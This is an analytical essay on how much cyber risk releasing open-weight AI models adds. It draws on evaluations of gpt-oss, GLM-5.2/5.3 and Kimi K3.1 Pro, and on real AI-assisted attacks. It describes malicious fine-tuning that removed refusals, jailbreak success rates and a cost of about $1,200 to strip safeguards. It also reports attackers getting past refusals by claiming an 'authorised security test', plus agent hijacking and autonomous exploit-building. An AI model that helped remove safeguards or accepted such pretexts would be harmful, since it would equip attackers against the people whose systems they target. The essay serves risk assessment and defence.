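The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true of some tasks and false of others. K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 showed no measurable difference on Doing Life, but in July the gap in writing full exploits was 0 of 41 against an average of 20. The third premise is plausible but unmeasured. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3. They judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, and add that defenders can benefit from the model too. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

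On the other side are people who think that the added harm depends on capability beyond what is already available:

1. Attackers already have AI models, hacking tools and published exploits.
2. A new model that does nothing these can't do, at a similar cost, gives attackers nothing new.
3. So a release adds harm only if it goes beyond what attackers already have.

Moonshot reasoned this way when it set out to keep K3.1 Pro's hacking skill below that of models already available. There is also some evidence for this reasoning. Epoch AI reports that sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview pointed to GPT-5.5, which scored about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and whose launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This counts against the idea that releasing a high-scoring model is enough to cause a disaster. It doesn't show that control properties are unimportant, because GPT-5.5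 is a closed model and OpenAI could monitor its use.

The two sides disagree mainly about which models count as "available". Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months, and by that standard the release added little. But an attacker who wants to avoid a provider's monitoring can't use those models freely. Compared with the models people could already download, K3.1 Pro added quite a lot, since AISI says it was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on the new ranges. This second comparison seems better for an attack that takes hundreds of requests, which a provider would probably notice. Moonshot's comparison is reasonable for a single question that a closed model would answer anyway.

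### Marginal risk and many small steps

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it. Here they are, with Kimi K3.1 Pro as an example:

1. *Identify the threat.* Criminals could use the model to break into small companies and demand a ransom.
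2. *Assess the existing risk.* Ransomware gangs already do this, with and without AI.
3. *Assess the existing defences.* Companies have antivirus software, security updates and backups.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* AISI's test shows that the model can attack a small network by itself. It doesn't show how many more companies a gang could break into with K3.1 Pro than with GLM-5.3 or its usual tools.
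5. *Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk.* Companies can install updates faster, for example, and use similar models to look for their own weaknesses.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The range had no active defenders, and nobody knows how many criminals would use the model.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of open models, they found the research too incomplete to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk from automated vulnerability detection to be low at the time. That was more than two years before K3.1 Pro, and the fourth step would probably give a different result today. The framework is still useful because it requires a comparison, which a benchmark score alone doesn't provide.

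Comparing each release only with what is already available can miss a large increase in risk that comes in small steps. Suppose a government allows any release that raises attackers' success rate by no more than two percentage points over what is already available. Ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds two points. Every release passes because the models before it count as already available, but together they raise attackers' success rate by 20 points.

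Actual increases between models have been larger than that. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in the joint British and American report, and Kimi K3 scored 32% a month later. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, about 22 points above K3 and about 30 above GLM-5.2, though this result isn't strictly comparable because Z.ai ran the test itself.

One remedy is to keep the baseline constant, for example at what people could download on January 1, 2026, and compare every later release with it. This shows the total change, which governments and companies need to know to plan their defences. It is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to release one model. If nine of the ten models are already public, withholding the tenth prevents only two points of the increase. The developer's decision can still have larger effects, because others build on what it publishes and later models often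 start from earlier ones, as K3.1 Pro did from K3.

The choice between open and closed models as the baseline matters more over time. AISI found in December that open-weight models had become better at hacking while their lag behind closed models had stayed about the same. If the best closed model counts as already available, an open-weight model that is always four months behind it will never add marginal risk, no matter how good at hacking both become.

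## How released models are tested on these properties

Evaluators who compare a new open-weight model with existing ones usually test the version the developer published. But people can change that version after downloading it, so a model that adds little risk at release may add more after someone retrains it.

### Why the published version gives only a lower bound

Developers of earlier open-weight models mostly estimated harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss before its release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they objected that refusal rates cover only the released version, which a determined attacker can retrain.

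Testing only the published version of a model can understate what it could do after retraining. Gryphon Free Response, a biology test, asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The published version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained it, it scored higher than human experts, who get about 20%.

A published model's score is therefore a lower bound on what its weights allow:

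score as published ≤ best score testers reach ≤ best score an equally equipped attacker could reach

Testers can change the model or leave it as it is, so their best score can't be lower than the published version's. But they only have time to try some of the possible changes, and an attacker with the same resources may find a better one. A low score therefore can't prove that a model is safe, although a high score can show that it is dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger on this limit of AI tests in general: "They cannot show that it is safe." The paper also cites Anthropic, which tested Claude Opus 4.6 extensively and still couldn't rule out that it would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

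A low score can also go out of date quickly. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and within weeks Z.ai reported on its page for *GLM-5.3* that further training of the same base model had more than doubled its results on exploitation benchmarks. But few attackers have Z.ai's resources, so testers also have to specify which attackers their worst-case estimate covers.

### What a worst-case test adds

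A worst-case test estimates how much harm a capable attacker could do with the weights. The tester removes the model's refusals and then tries to train it in the dangerous skill being tested. The tester also gives it the tools an attacker would have, such as a web browser, hacking software and an agent program, and lets it make repeated attempts.

The result depends on how much money, time and skill the tester puts in. A model that is still harmless after $200 of retraining may not be after $1 million. Zhang argues that evaluators should describe the attacker before they start, using six attributes:

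- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field, such as biology
- organisational capacity
- infrastructure
- money
- time available

Zhang compares this to clinical trials, in which researchers commit to a method of analysis before they see the data. Without such a commitment, a developer could run the test first and then pick an attacker weak enough to make the model look safe.

Zhang describes three main ways to test for misuse. Automated tests are the cheapest. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, come closest to measuring how much the model helps. OpenAI used automated tests for gpt-oss and, in biology, compared the model's scores with those of human experts.

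### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on one. This attacker has technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect data, and at least $1 million for computing. The researchers played this role themselves, using a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools, and called the method malicious fine-tuning.

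The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost 0%, and the model's scores on general tests such as GPQA held up. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking, and didn't publish either.

The biology version practised on questions about laboratory work and learned to make better use of a web browser. The researchers compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba:

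| Test | What it asks for | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that textbooks leave out | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on creating a threat | Worse | No measurable difference |
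| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished laboratory instructions | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | Virology and laboratory skills | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |

TroubleshootingBench tests how well a model can debug laboratory instructions. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online, so a model couldn't have memorised them. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than human experts, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this task.

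Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The study also reports that OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without this filtering. A model may still learn most of what is in a dataset from half of it, so this is a much weaker test of filtering than *Deep Ignorance*, which removed nearly everything on the topic.

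### Why the hacking version barely improved

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a program or file to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level exercises and five small cyber ranges for the final test.

The training raised the score on the professional exercises by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. On the ranges, all the models failed every time unless the researchers gave them hints.

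Removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser had helped most in biology, but they made little difference in hacking. The published model never refused the hacking tasks in the first place. The model didn't try the browser in 74% of attempts, and what it found there helped in only 4%. Most failures came from mistakes that have little to do with hacking, such as misjudging how long commands would take, misusing tools, or giving up on approaches that were working.

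The researchers also tried training the model on another model's successful solutions and having it choose between several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points. More retries would help, but the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code on a private machine, but doing so on a company's live network would probably set off an alarm.

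Z.ai had much more success a year later. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. OpenAI had tried broadly the same approach. The results probably differed partly because GLM-5.3's base model was better at long tasks, so practice could improve its hacking instead of ending in basic mistakes. OpenAI's exercises were also limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI's study is good evidence about gpt-oss, but it doesn't show that further training generally adds little to a model's hacking skill.

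### The decision to release gpt-oss

According to the model card, OpenAI tested whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the company's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model didn't reach "High" in either field, even after fine-tuning with what the company called its "field-leading training stack".

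OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored about as well as the published gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability and that the added risk was small. These results contributed to the decision to publish the model.

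This was an unusually demanding test for a developer to run on its own model, and the developer reported the weaknesses in its method. But the developer had a stake in the outcome, and its staff chose both the attacks and the benchmarks. SecureBio's tests are a partial check on the biology results.

### Problems with using existing models as the baseline

OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible with rival open-weight models as published. This makes gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous, which is a cautious choice for estimating how much risk it adds. But the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the rivals could become with similar fine-tuning. If nobody had tested DeepSeek R1 in the same way, it isn't very reassuring that gpt-oss was only slightly more capable.

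Equal scores in the comparison with o3 would not have meant equal risk, because OpenAI could still monitor and ban people who misused o3. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to stand in for what an attacker could get through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they treated test scores as the only factor, and that differences in how easily people can fine-tune or run a model might matter too.

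Showing that a model is no better than others also does little to establish how dangerous it is in absolute terms. Zhang points out that in OpenAI's tests of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the best open and closed models came within five percentage points of estimated human expert performance. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that many small steps could add up, and recommended considering absolute risk as well.

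Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. No model in the gpt-oss study completed a range without hints. In December 2026, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the Doing Life range in three of ten attempts. The ranges are different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but Doing Life has 23 steps, and OpenAI described four of its own five ranges as easy. A developer could now publish a model that is much better at hacking than gpt-oss and truthfully say that it doesn't advance the open-weight frontier.

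A fixed threshold avoids this problem. A developer that applied OpenAI's threshold to a model like K3.1 Pro would have to judge what the model could do, however many similar models were already available. OpenAI itself relied mainly on the threshold in cybersecurity, since it compared gpt-oss only with o3 and not with other open-weight models.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the 8-bit version on servers it rented. To check that compression hadn't degraded the model, CAISI reproduced two of the scores Z.ai had reported.

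To test whether GLM-5.2 refuses harmful requests, CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking and sent them both unaltered and with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The model refused most of them either way. When a jailbreak did get an answer, the answer was often less detailed, so the compliance rate alone overstates how useful the jailbreak is.

CAISI also gave the model ten tasks from ExploitBench, each of which required it to develop an exploit over as many as 300 messages. None of the messages mentioned a malicious purpose, and the model never refused. Someone who wants an exploit can leave out what it is for, so the refusals in the other test provide little protection. As with Kimi K3, the safety gap for this kind of work is close to zero.

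CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking better than other open-weight models. In this kind of attack, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. This resistance helps protect a company that uses GLM-5.2 to handle its email, but it doesn't prevent someone from using the model to attack others.

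CAISI called its refusal results a lower bound because it tested misuse only through prompts, not with modified copies of the model. This limitation matters less for the exploit tests, which the model attempted even without modification, than for the biology tests.

### Testing GLM-5.3

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, 2026. According to Fasano and colleagues, it found the model to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Fasano's team at Anthropic published its own analysis. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the main results:

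| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) | 56 of 410 attempts (13.7%) |
| Full takeover of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

Neither difference is large enough to show that Mythos Preview is better. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws, so the 410 attempts were probably ten per flaw. Attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, so the results are less certain than they would be if all 410 attempts were independent.

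GLM-5.3 scored 4% on the takeover test, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, and Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. The difference in scores is weak evidence by itself. If each model had one attempt at each of the 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 2% would still fail all of them about 13% of the time. But other tests also found a large improvement. An evaluation published by Japan's AI Safety Institute on October 30 found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

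Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, while Anthropic reported 12.2%, probably because they counted different things. CAISI's version of the benchmark gives a model credit for up to 16 steps on each flaw, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. A model can therefore earn many points without finishing an exploit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% by CAISI's method, so GLM-5.3 is slightly behind it on both measures.

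GLM-5.3 was further behind Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai gave Mythos 5 a score of 78.0% on ExploitBench. With six hours per task on ExploitGym, Mythos 5 solved 247 tasks and GLM-5.3 solved 130.

Anthropic also tried the model on flaws that nobody had reported. One researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. According to Vonk, it found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This is strong evidence of real ability, because a model can't recall a flaw that nobody has published. But a professional security researcher ran the test, and a beginner might not have known where to point the model or what to do when it got stuck.

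The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash produced a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's API prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026). Flash has fewer than half as many weights as the full model and runs on cheaper hardware. The price would be easier to interpret with the number and cost of failed attempts.

### How well GLM-5.3's safeguards held up

In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

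Even the lowest of these rates gives little protection on a private copy, where the attacker can try again without anyone noticing. At a 64% success rate, at least one of three independent attempts would work about 95% of the time.

An attacker may still prefer to remove the refusals permanently, especially for an agent that has to make hundreds of requests. Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200, a tiny sum for a criminal group. That is at least six times what Lermen and colleagues spent on the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, but GLM-5.3 has more than ten times as many weights.

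Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it benefits if customers and governments think open-weight models are dangerous. CAISI, the Japanese institute and Z.ai itself all describe GLM-5.3 as very capable, so the findings about its hacking skill don't depend on Anthropic's account alone. The comparison of safeguards calls for more caution, because Anthropic chose simple techniques that its own filters should already block. A tester with no stake in either company could have picked techniques that worked better against Claude.

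On its page for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai describes the model's hacking skill as "emergent" and says that it developed faster than expected as training increased. This unexpected improvement is another reason to test each new version instead of relying on results from the last one.

### When the results arrive

The timing of a test matters more for an open-weight model because the developer can't withdraw the model after release. NIST released CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 on July 17, a month after Z.ai published the weights. For GLM-5.3, CAISI's assessment came 23 days after the weights, Anthropic's 35 days after, and Japan's 66 days after. Defenders can use such results to decide what to prepare for, and the results can influence later releases, but they come too late to affect the release of the model tested.

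Open-weight models can be tested before release. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety work. Two weeks is long enough for many automated tests, but may be too short for outsiders to retrain a model with 753 billion weights, measure what it has learned, and try again with a better method.

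### Which control properties the evaluators covered

All of these evaluators measured capability, but they covered the control properties unevenly. In the table, "stated" means that the evaluator described a property without testing it, "assumed" means that the evaluator took it for granted in the test, and a dash means that the evaluator's main findings don't address it.

| Evaluator and model | Portability | Modifiability | Low cost of repeated use | No provider monitoring | No central patching or recall |
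|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss | Assumed | Measured, by removing refusals and adding skills | Partly measured, in attempts but not dollars | Stated | Stated |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Shown, by running a downloaded copy | Stated; measured resistance to prompts only | – | Assumed, by testing without outer safeguards | – |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Stated | Stated | Measured, at advertised API prices | Stated | Stated |
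| Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 | Stated | Measured resistance to simple bypasses; Vonk reports a removal cost | One attack priced at $20.40 | – | – |

Only OpenAI retrained a model and reported in detail what the retrained model could do. CAISI and Anthropic tested how well safeguards resist people who can only type requests, the main worry with a closed model. For an open-weight model, these tests measure protection only against people who don't modify the weights or find a modified copy.

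Cost is probably the main reason outside evaluators rarely retrain these models. Running GLM-5.2 at 8 bits takes one powerful server, but training a model of that size takes far more memory, as well as staff who know how to do it. A developer already has the hardware and training software, but it also has a reason not to search thoroughly for results that would delay a release.

Evaluators take it as given that developers can't monitor or recall open weights, which is reasonable because no laboratory test would change that. But the effects vary by model. Someone who can run a model only through a hosting company is still subject to any monitoring that company does, while someone running a small model on a laptop is not monitored. Evaluators could measure how much of a model's dangerous capability remains in a version that fits on a laptop.

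### What a fuller test would report

A capability score would be much more informative alongside a few other results, most of which evaluators have already produced for at least one model:

| Question | What to report | Existing figures |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is it to remove the safeguards? | Money, time and skill needed, and how often the method works | About $1,200 for GLM-5.3, according to Vonk |
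| What can the model do afterwards? | The same benchmarks, before and after removal | Little or no loss on general tests for gpt-oss |
| What can further training add? | Gains at several budgets, such as $1,000, $100,000 and $1 million | Almost nothing in hacking for gpt-oss at the highest of these budgets |
| What hardware does it need? | The cheapest machine that runs it, and how much skill compression costs | One eight-chip server for GLM-5.3 at 8 bits |
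| What does a success cost? | Total spending on all attempts, divided by successes | $224 per success on one of Irregular's tests |

The results should come from the same version of the model. GLM-5.3's record currently combines an exploit rate for the full model, an attack price for Flash and a removal cost from a separate calculation, so nobody can safely add them up. Suppose, however, that a single test found that removing the safeguards cost $1,200, each attempt cost $20, and 12% of attempts worked. Someone who made 100 attempts would then pay:

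($1,200 + 100 × $20) ÷ 12 ≈ $267 per success

Someone who downloaded a copy from which another person had already removed the safeguards would pay only $2,000 ÷ 12, or about $167. Removing the safeguards adds noticeably to the first attacker's costs but nothing to later attackers' costs, and a refusal rate wouldn't measure this difference.

Testing against several kinds of attacker would be more useful than testing against only the worst case. OpenAI's attacker with a million-dollar budget is a sensible choice for ruling out a disaster, but a small company wants to know what a criminal with a rented server and a few hundred dollars could do. Zhang's attributes could describe both attackers, and the evaluator could run the same benchmarks for each.

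A developer cannot recall a released model, but evaluators could measure how widely an old version stays in use after the developer publishes a corrected one. They could count how many hosting companies switch within a month and how many public projects still name the old version. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar when they searched public software for models that a security database had flagged. These counts would miss private copies, so the real share of people still using the old version could be higher.

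## What real attacks and defensive uses show

Most reports of AI-assisted attacks don't name the model, but in a few cases the attacker's files show that it was an open-weight one. Unlike laboratory tests, these cases show which control properties attackers have used.

### Attacks in which the model is known

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found emails to government officials with an attached ZIP file disguised as a ministry document. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that the file contained LameHug, a program that steals information, and that CERT-UA linked it with "moderate" confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. According to The Hacker News (2025), the program sent written descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned. These commands collected basic facts about the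 computer and searched for documents. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026) calls it the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack.

The attackers used Qwen through Hugging Face's hosting service rather than running their own copy, so Hugging Face could have logged their requests and cut them off. A closed model would probably have served just as well, since a request to list a computer's files is harmless by itself. Ordinary code might have too, because the attackers already knew what they wanted and had fixed the task descriptions in advance. How well the attack worked is unknown.

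A month later, the security company ESET announced PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write its attack scripts. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University rather than a case of criminal misuse. It still shows that ransomware can use a downloaded model whose developer can't monitor it. A closed model could also have written the scripts, but its provider could have disabled the program by closing one account.

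In the 2026 case with the strongest evidence, a Chinese-speaking attacker based in Zhuhai used a DeepSeek model to run attacks. The log of one session in May contains no human input after the first instruction. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the attacker's logs, passwords and target lists after the attacker's AI agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed them to the internet.

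The model chose a known flaw in a program for building AI applications, downloaded a public exploit, and searched 84 servers. Only one ran a vulnerable version, and its settings blocked the attack. The model then picked a more popular program, sampled about 100 of the 25,209 exposed servers running it in China, and found three with vulnerable versions. That attack failed too, because the servers required a login. The same attacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

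This attacker used DeepSeek's own hosted service, so DeepSeek could have monitored the requests and banned the account. Closed models could also do this work, but their providers hindered it. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks this is probably why the attacker settled on DeepSeek. The attacker relied on a permissive provider rather than a private copy of the model, but a private copy would have been available if DeepSeek had blocked the attacker's access.

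### Attacks in which the model is uncertain

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, says that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for routine work and for writing malware. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) adds that the researchers couldn't always identify the model. They said DeepSeek is popular with hackers in China partly because it is customisable. The increase may have other causes, such as new orders from the government.

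In another case, an AI system attacked Taiwanese government agencies over four days in July 2026. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the system ran up to eight agents at once, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The agent software was open source, but the model may not have been, since such software works with Claude or ChatGPT as easily as with DeepSeek. Dream, the Israeli company that analysed the attack, couldn't determine which model was used. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by claiming that the attack was an authorised security test, and the espionage group that used Claude in 2025 made a similar claim.

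| Case | Evidence for the model | Where the model ran | Control property that mattered | Would a closed model have served? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Firm: Qwen | Hugging Face's service | None clearly | Probably |
| PromptLock (research) | Firm: gpt-oss | Private copy | No provider monitoring | Yes, until the provider noticed |
| Unit 42's case | Firm: DeepSeek | DeepSeek's service | None directly | It had the skill, but OpenAI blocked requests |
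| TeamT5's cases | Partial: DeepSeek and others | Unknown | Possibly modifiability | Unknown |
| Taiwanese agencies | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

None of these attacks clearly involved a criminal running a private copy of a large model. Saxe warned of such use in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights. Saxe argued that providers' logging had until then helped limit attackers' use of the best models, and expected a black market in hosted copies of GLM-5.2.

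The known cases provide little evidence about whether this forecast was right, because private use is hard to observe and Unit 42's attacker was at work a month before GLM-5.2 came out. There is some evidence of demand. Forescout, a security company, looked at underground forums and found that criminals were more interested in commercial and open-source models than in models built for crime, which had performed poorly in its tests a year earlier.

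### The disclosures of October 2026

Developers disclosed so many severe flaws in about a week of October 2026 that people began to call the month "Black October". Silcock (2026), in *Is this the new cyber normal?*, lists eight incidents, including ones involving GitLab (a service for storing and sharing code) and Linux. The most serious was a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, that could let an attacker take over the computer running a site.

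Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, had used two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, to find the PHP flaws. An audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's developers had not fixed it, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

The developers planned to release the fix before anyone published the details, but news of the flaws leaked. Another company, Chainguard, heard that something was coming in PHP and found the same problem that night by asking a leading model to look for serious vulnerabilities. It later published its own fixes about six hours early. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an Amazon report that attackers were using the flaw by October 17, four days before the official fix. Several sites shut down or stopped accepting posts until they could install it.

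It isn't known which models the attackers used, if any. They may have found the flaw with a private copy of GLM-5.3 or a closed model, or heard about it from someone. So the PHP case is good evidence that AI is finding serious flaws, but not that open-weight models caused the surge.

The rise in disclosures also began before the strongest open-weight models came out. Epoch AI found that the number of severe vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. This followed the launch of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits. Some of the rise may reflect this spending rather than a better model. A disclosure usually means someone is fixing the flaw, so more disclosures don't necessarily mean more successful attacks.

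### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

An experiment that Epoch AI published on October 29 shows much more directly what an open-weight model can contribute to an attack. Mozilla puts security fixes into the Firefox browser's public source code before it ships them to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used these fixes to attack the version that people were still running.

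According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the researchers gave the model a copy of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't shipped yet and left it to work alone. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to recognise which ones mattered for security. It then had to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

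It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. Three stages of an attack are easy to run together here, and the experiment tested only two of them:

| Stage | What happened in the experiment |
|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Public fixes pointed the model to flaws, but it had to pick them out. It also used a flaw that nobody had published. |
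| Building an exploit | The model produced a working web page for all six versions. |
| Carrying out an attack | Not tested. An attacker would still have to bring people to the page, make use of what it stole and avoid getting caught. |

The thousand dollars doesn't include preparation. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on Firefox, or at least $17,000 per version, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. An attacker starting from scratch might spend less but would need some of the same expertise. As with uncensored derivatives, though, anyone who gets the finished setup from someone else can avoid most of that cost.

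The six successes are also not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all used the same unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's defences. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159, which should make the next attack harder. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of computing, although Ament and colleagues think better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

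No provider, including Z.ai, refused or blocked any of this work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, which a real attacker could also do. The experiment therefore didn't need a private copy of the model. An attacker would need one only if providers started to catch this kind of request.

### Why slow fixes matter more now

Software is exposed for two periods after its developer writes a fix. During the first, which Epoch AI studied, the fix is public but users can't install it yet. During the second, users can install the fix but some haven't. Security researchers call both periods the "patch gap".

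*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) covers the second period. It says that a large share of real harm comes from flaws that are already public, because the fix gives attackers a guide to the flaw and many systems still don't have it. People delay installing fixes because an update can break other software or require a restart at a bad time, such as the middle of the day at a hospital.

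The time left for attacks is roughly:

time for attacks = delay before release + delay before installation − time to build an exploit

Suppose a fix is public for 7 days before it ships, and a company takes another 14 days to install it. If an attacker needs 14 days to build an exploit, the company is exposed for 7 + 14 − 14 = 7 days. If a model can build one in 2 days, the company is exposed for 19 days. Even an instant exploit would add only 2 more days, so nearly all of the remaining danger comes from the delays in shipping and installing the fix.

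Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but an attacker who can build an exploit in two days could still have up to five days to use it before the next update. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them through testing faster, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Secrecy is difficult for projects that volunteers develop in public, and it may not work for long anywhere. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows update fixes without seeing the source code.

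Secrecy also depends on everyone keeping quiet, and in the PHP case not everyone did. OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). Under the plan, the software's maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been a disaster?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued a few weeks before the October disclosures that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. There would have been more attacks, but it would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". The argument goes like this:

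1. In April, people warned that a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would do enormous damage in the wrong hands.
2. GLM-5.3 has reached that level, and anyone can download it.
3. More than a month after its release, there was little public evidence that much had changed.
4. So the warnings were exaggerated.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes some of the warnings. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", because attackers would be able to exploit unknown flaws in almost all software. Lambert considers this last warning more reasonable than the others.

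The weakest part of the argument is the inference from GLM-5.3 in August to Mythos Preview in April. Defenders had four and a half months between the two, and Fasano and colleagues say that partners in Project Glasswing used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. These may not all have been fixed, but people had been repairing the software all summer by the time GLM-5.3 was released. GLM-5.3 did little visible damage, but that doesn't show what Mythos Preview would have done without this preparation.

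A month is also a short time, since criminals have to learn to use a new model and victims may not discover a break-in until much later. But the strongest warnings implied that something dramatic would happen fairly soon, and each month that passes without it makes them less convincing. Lambert is right that people can check this prediction.

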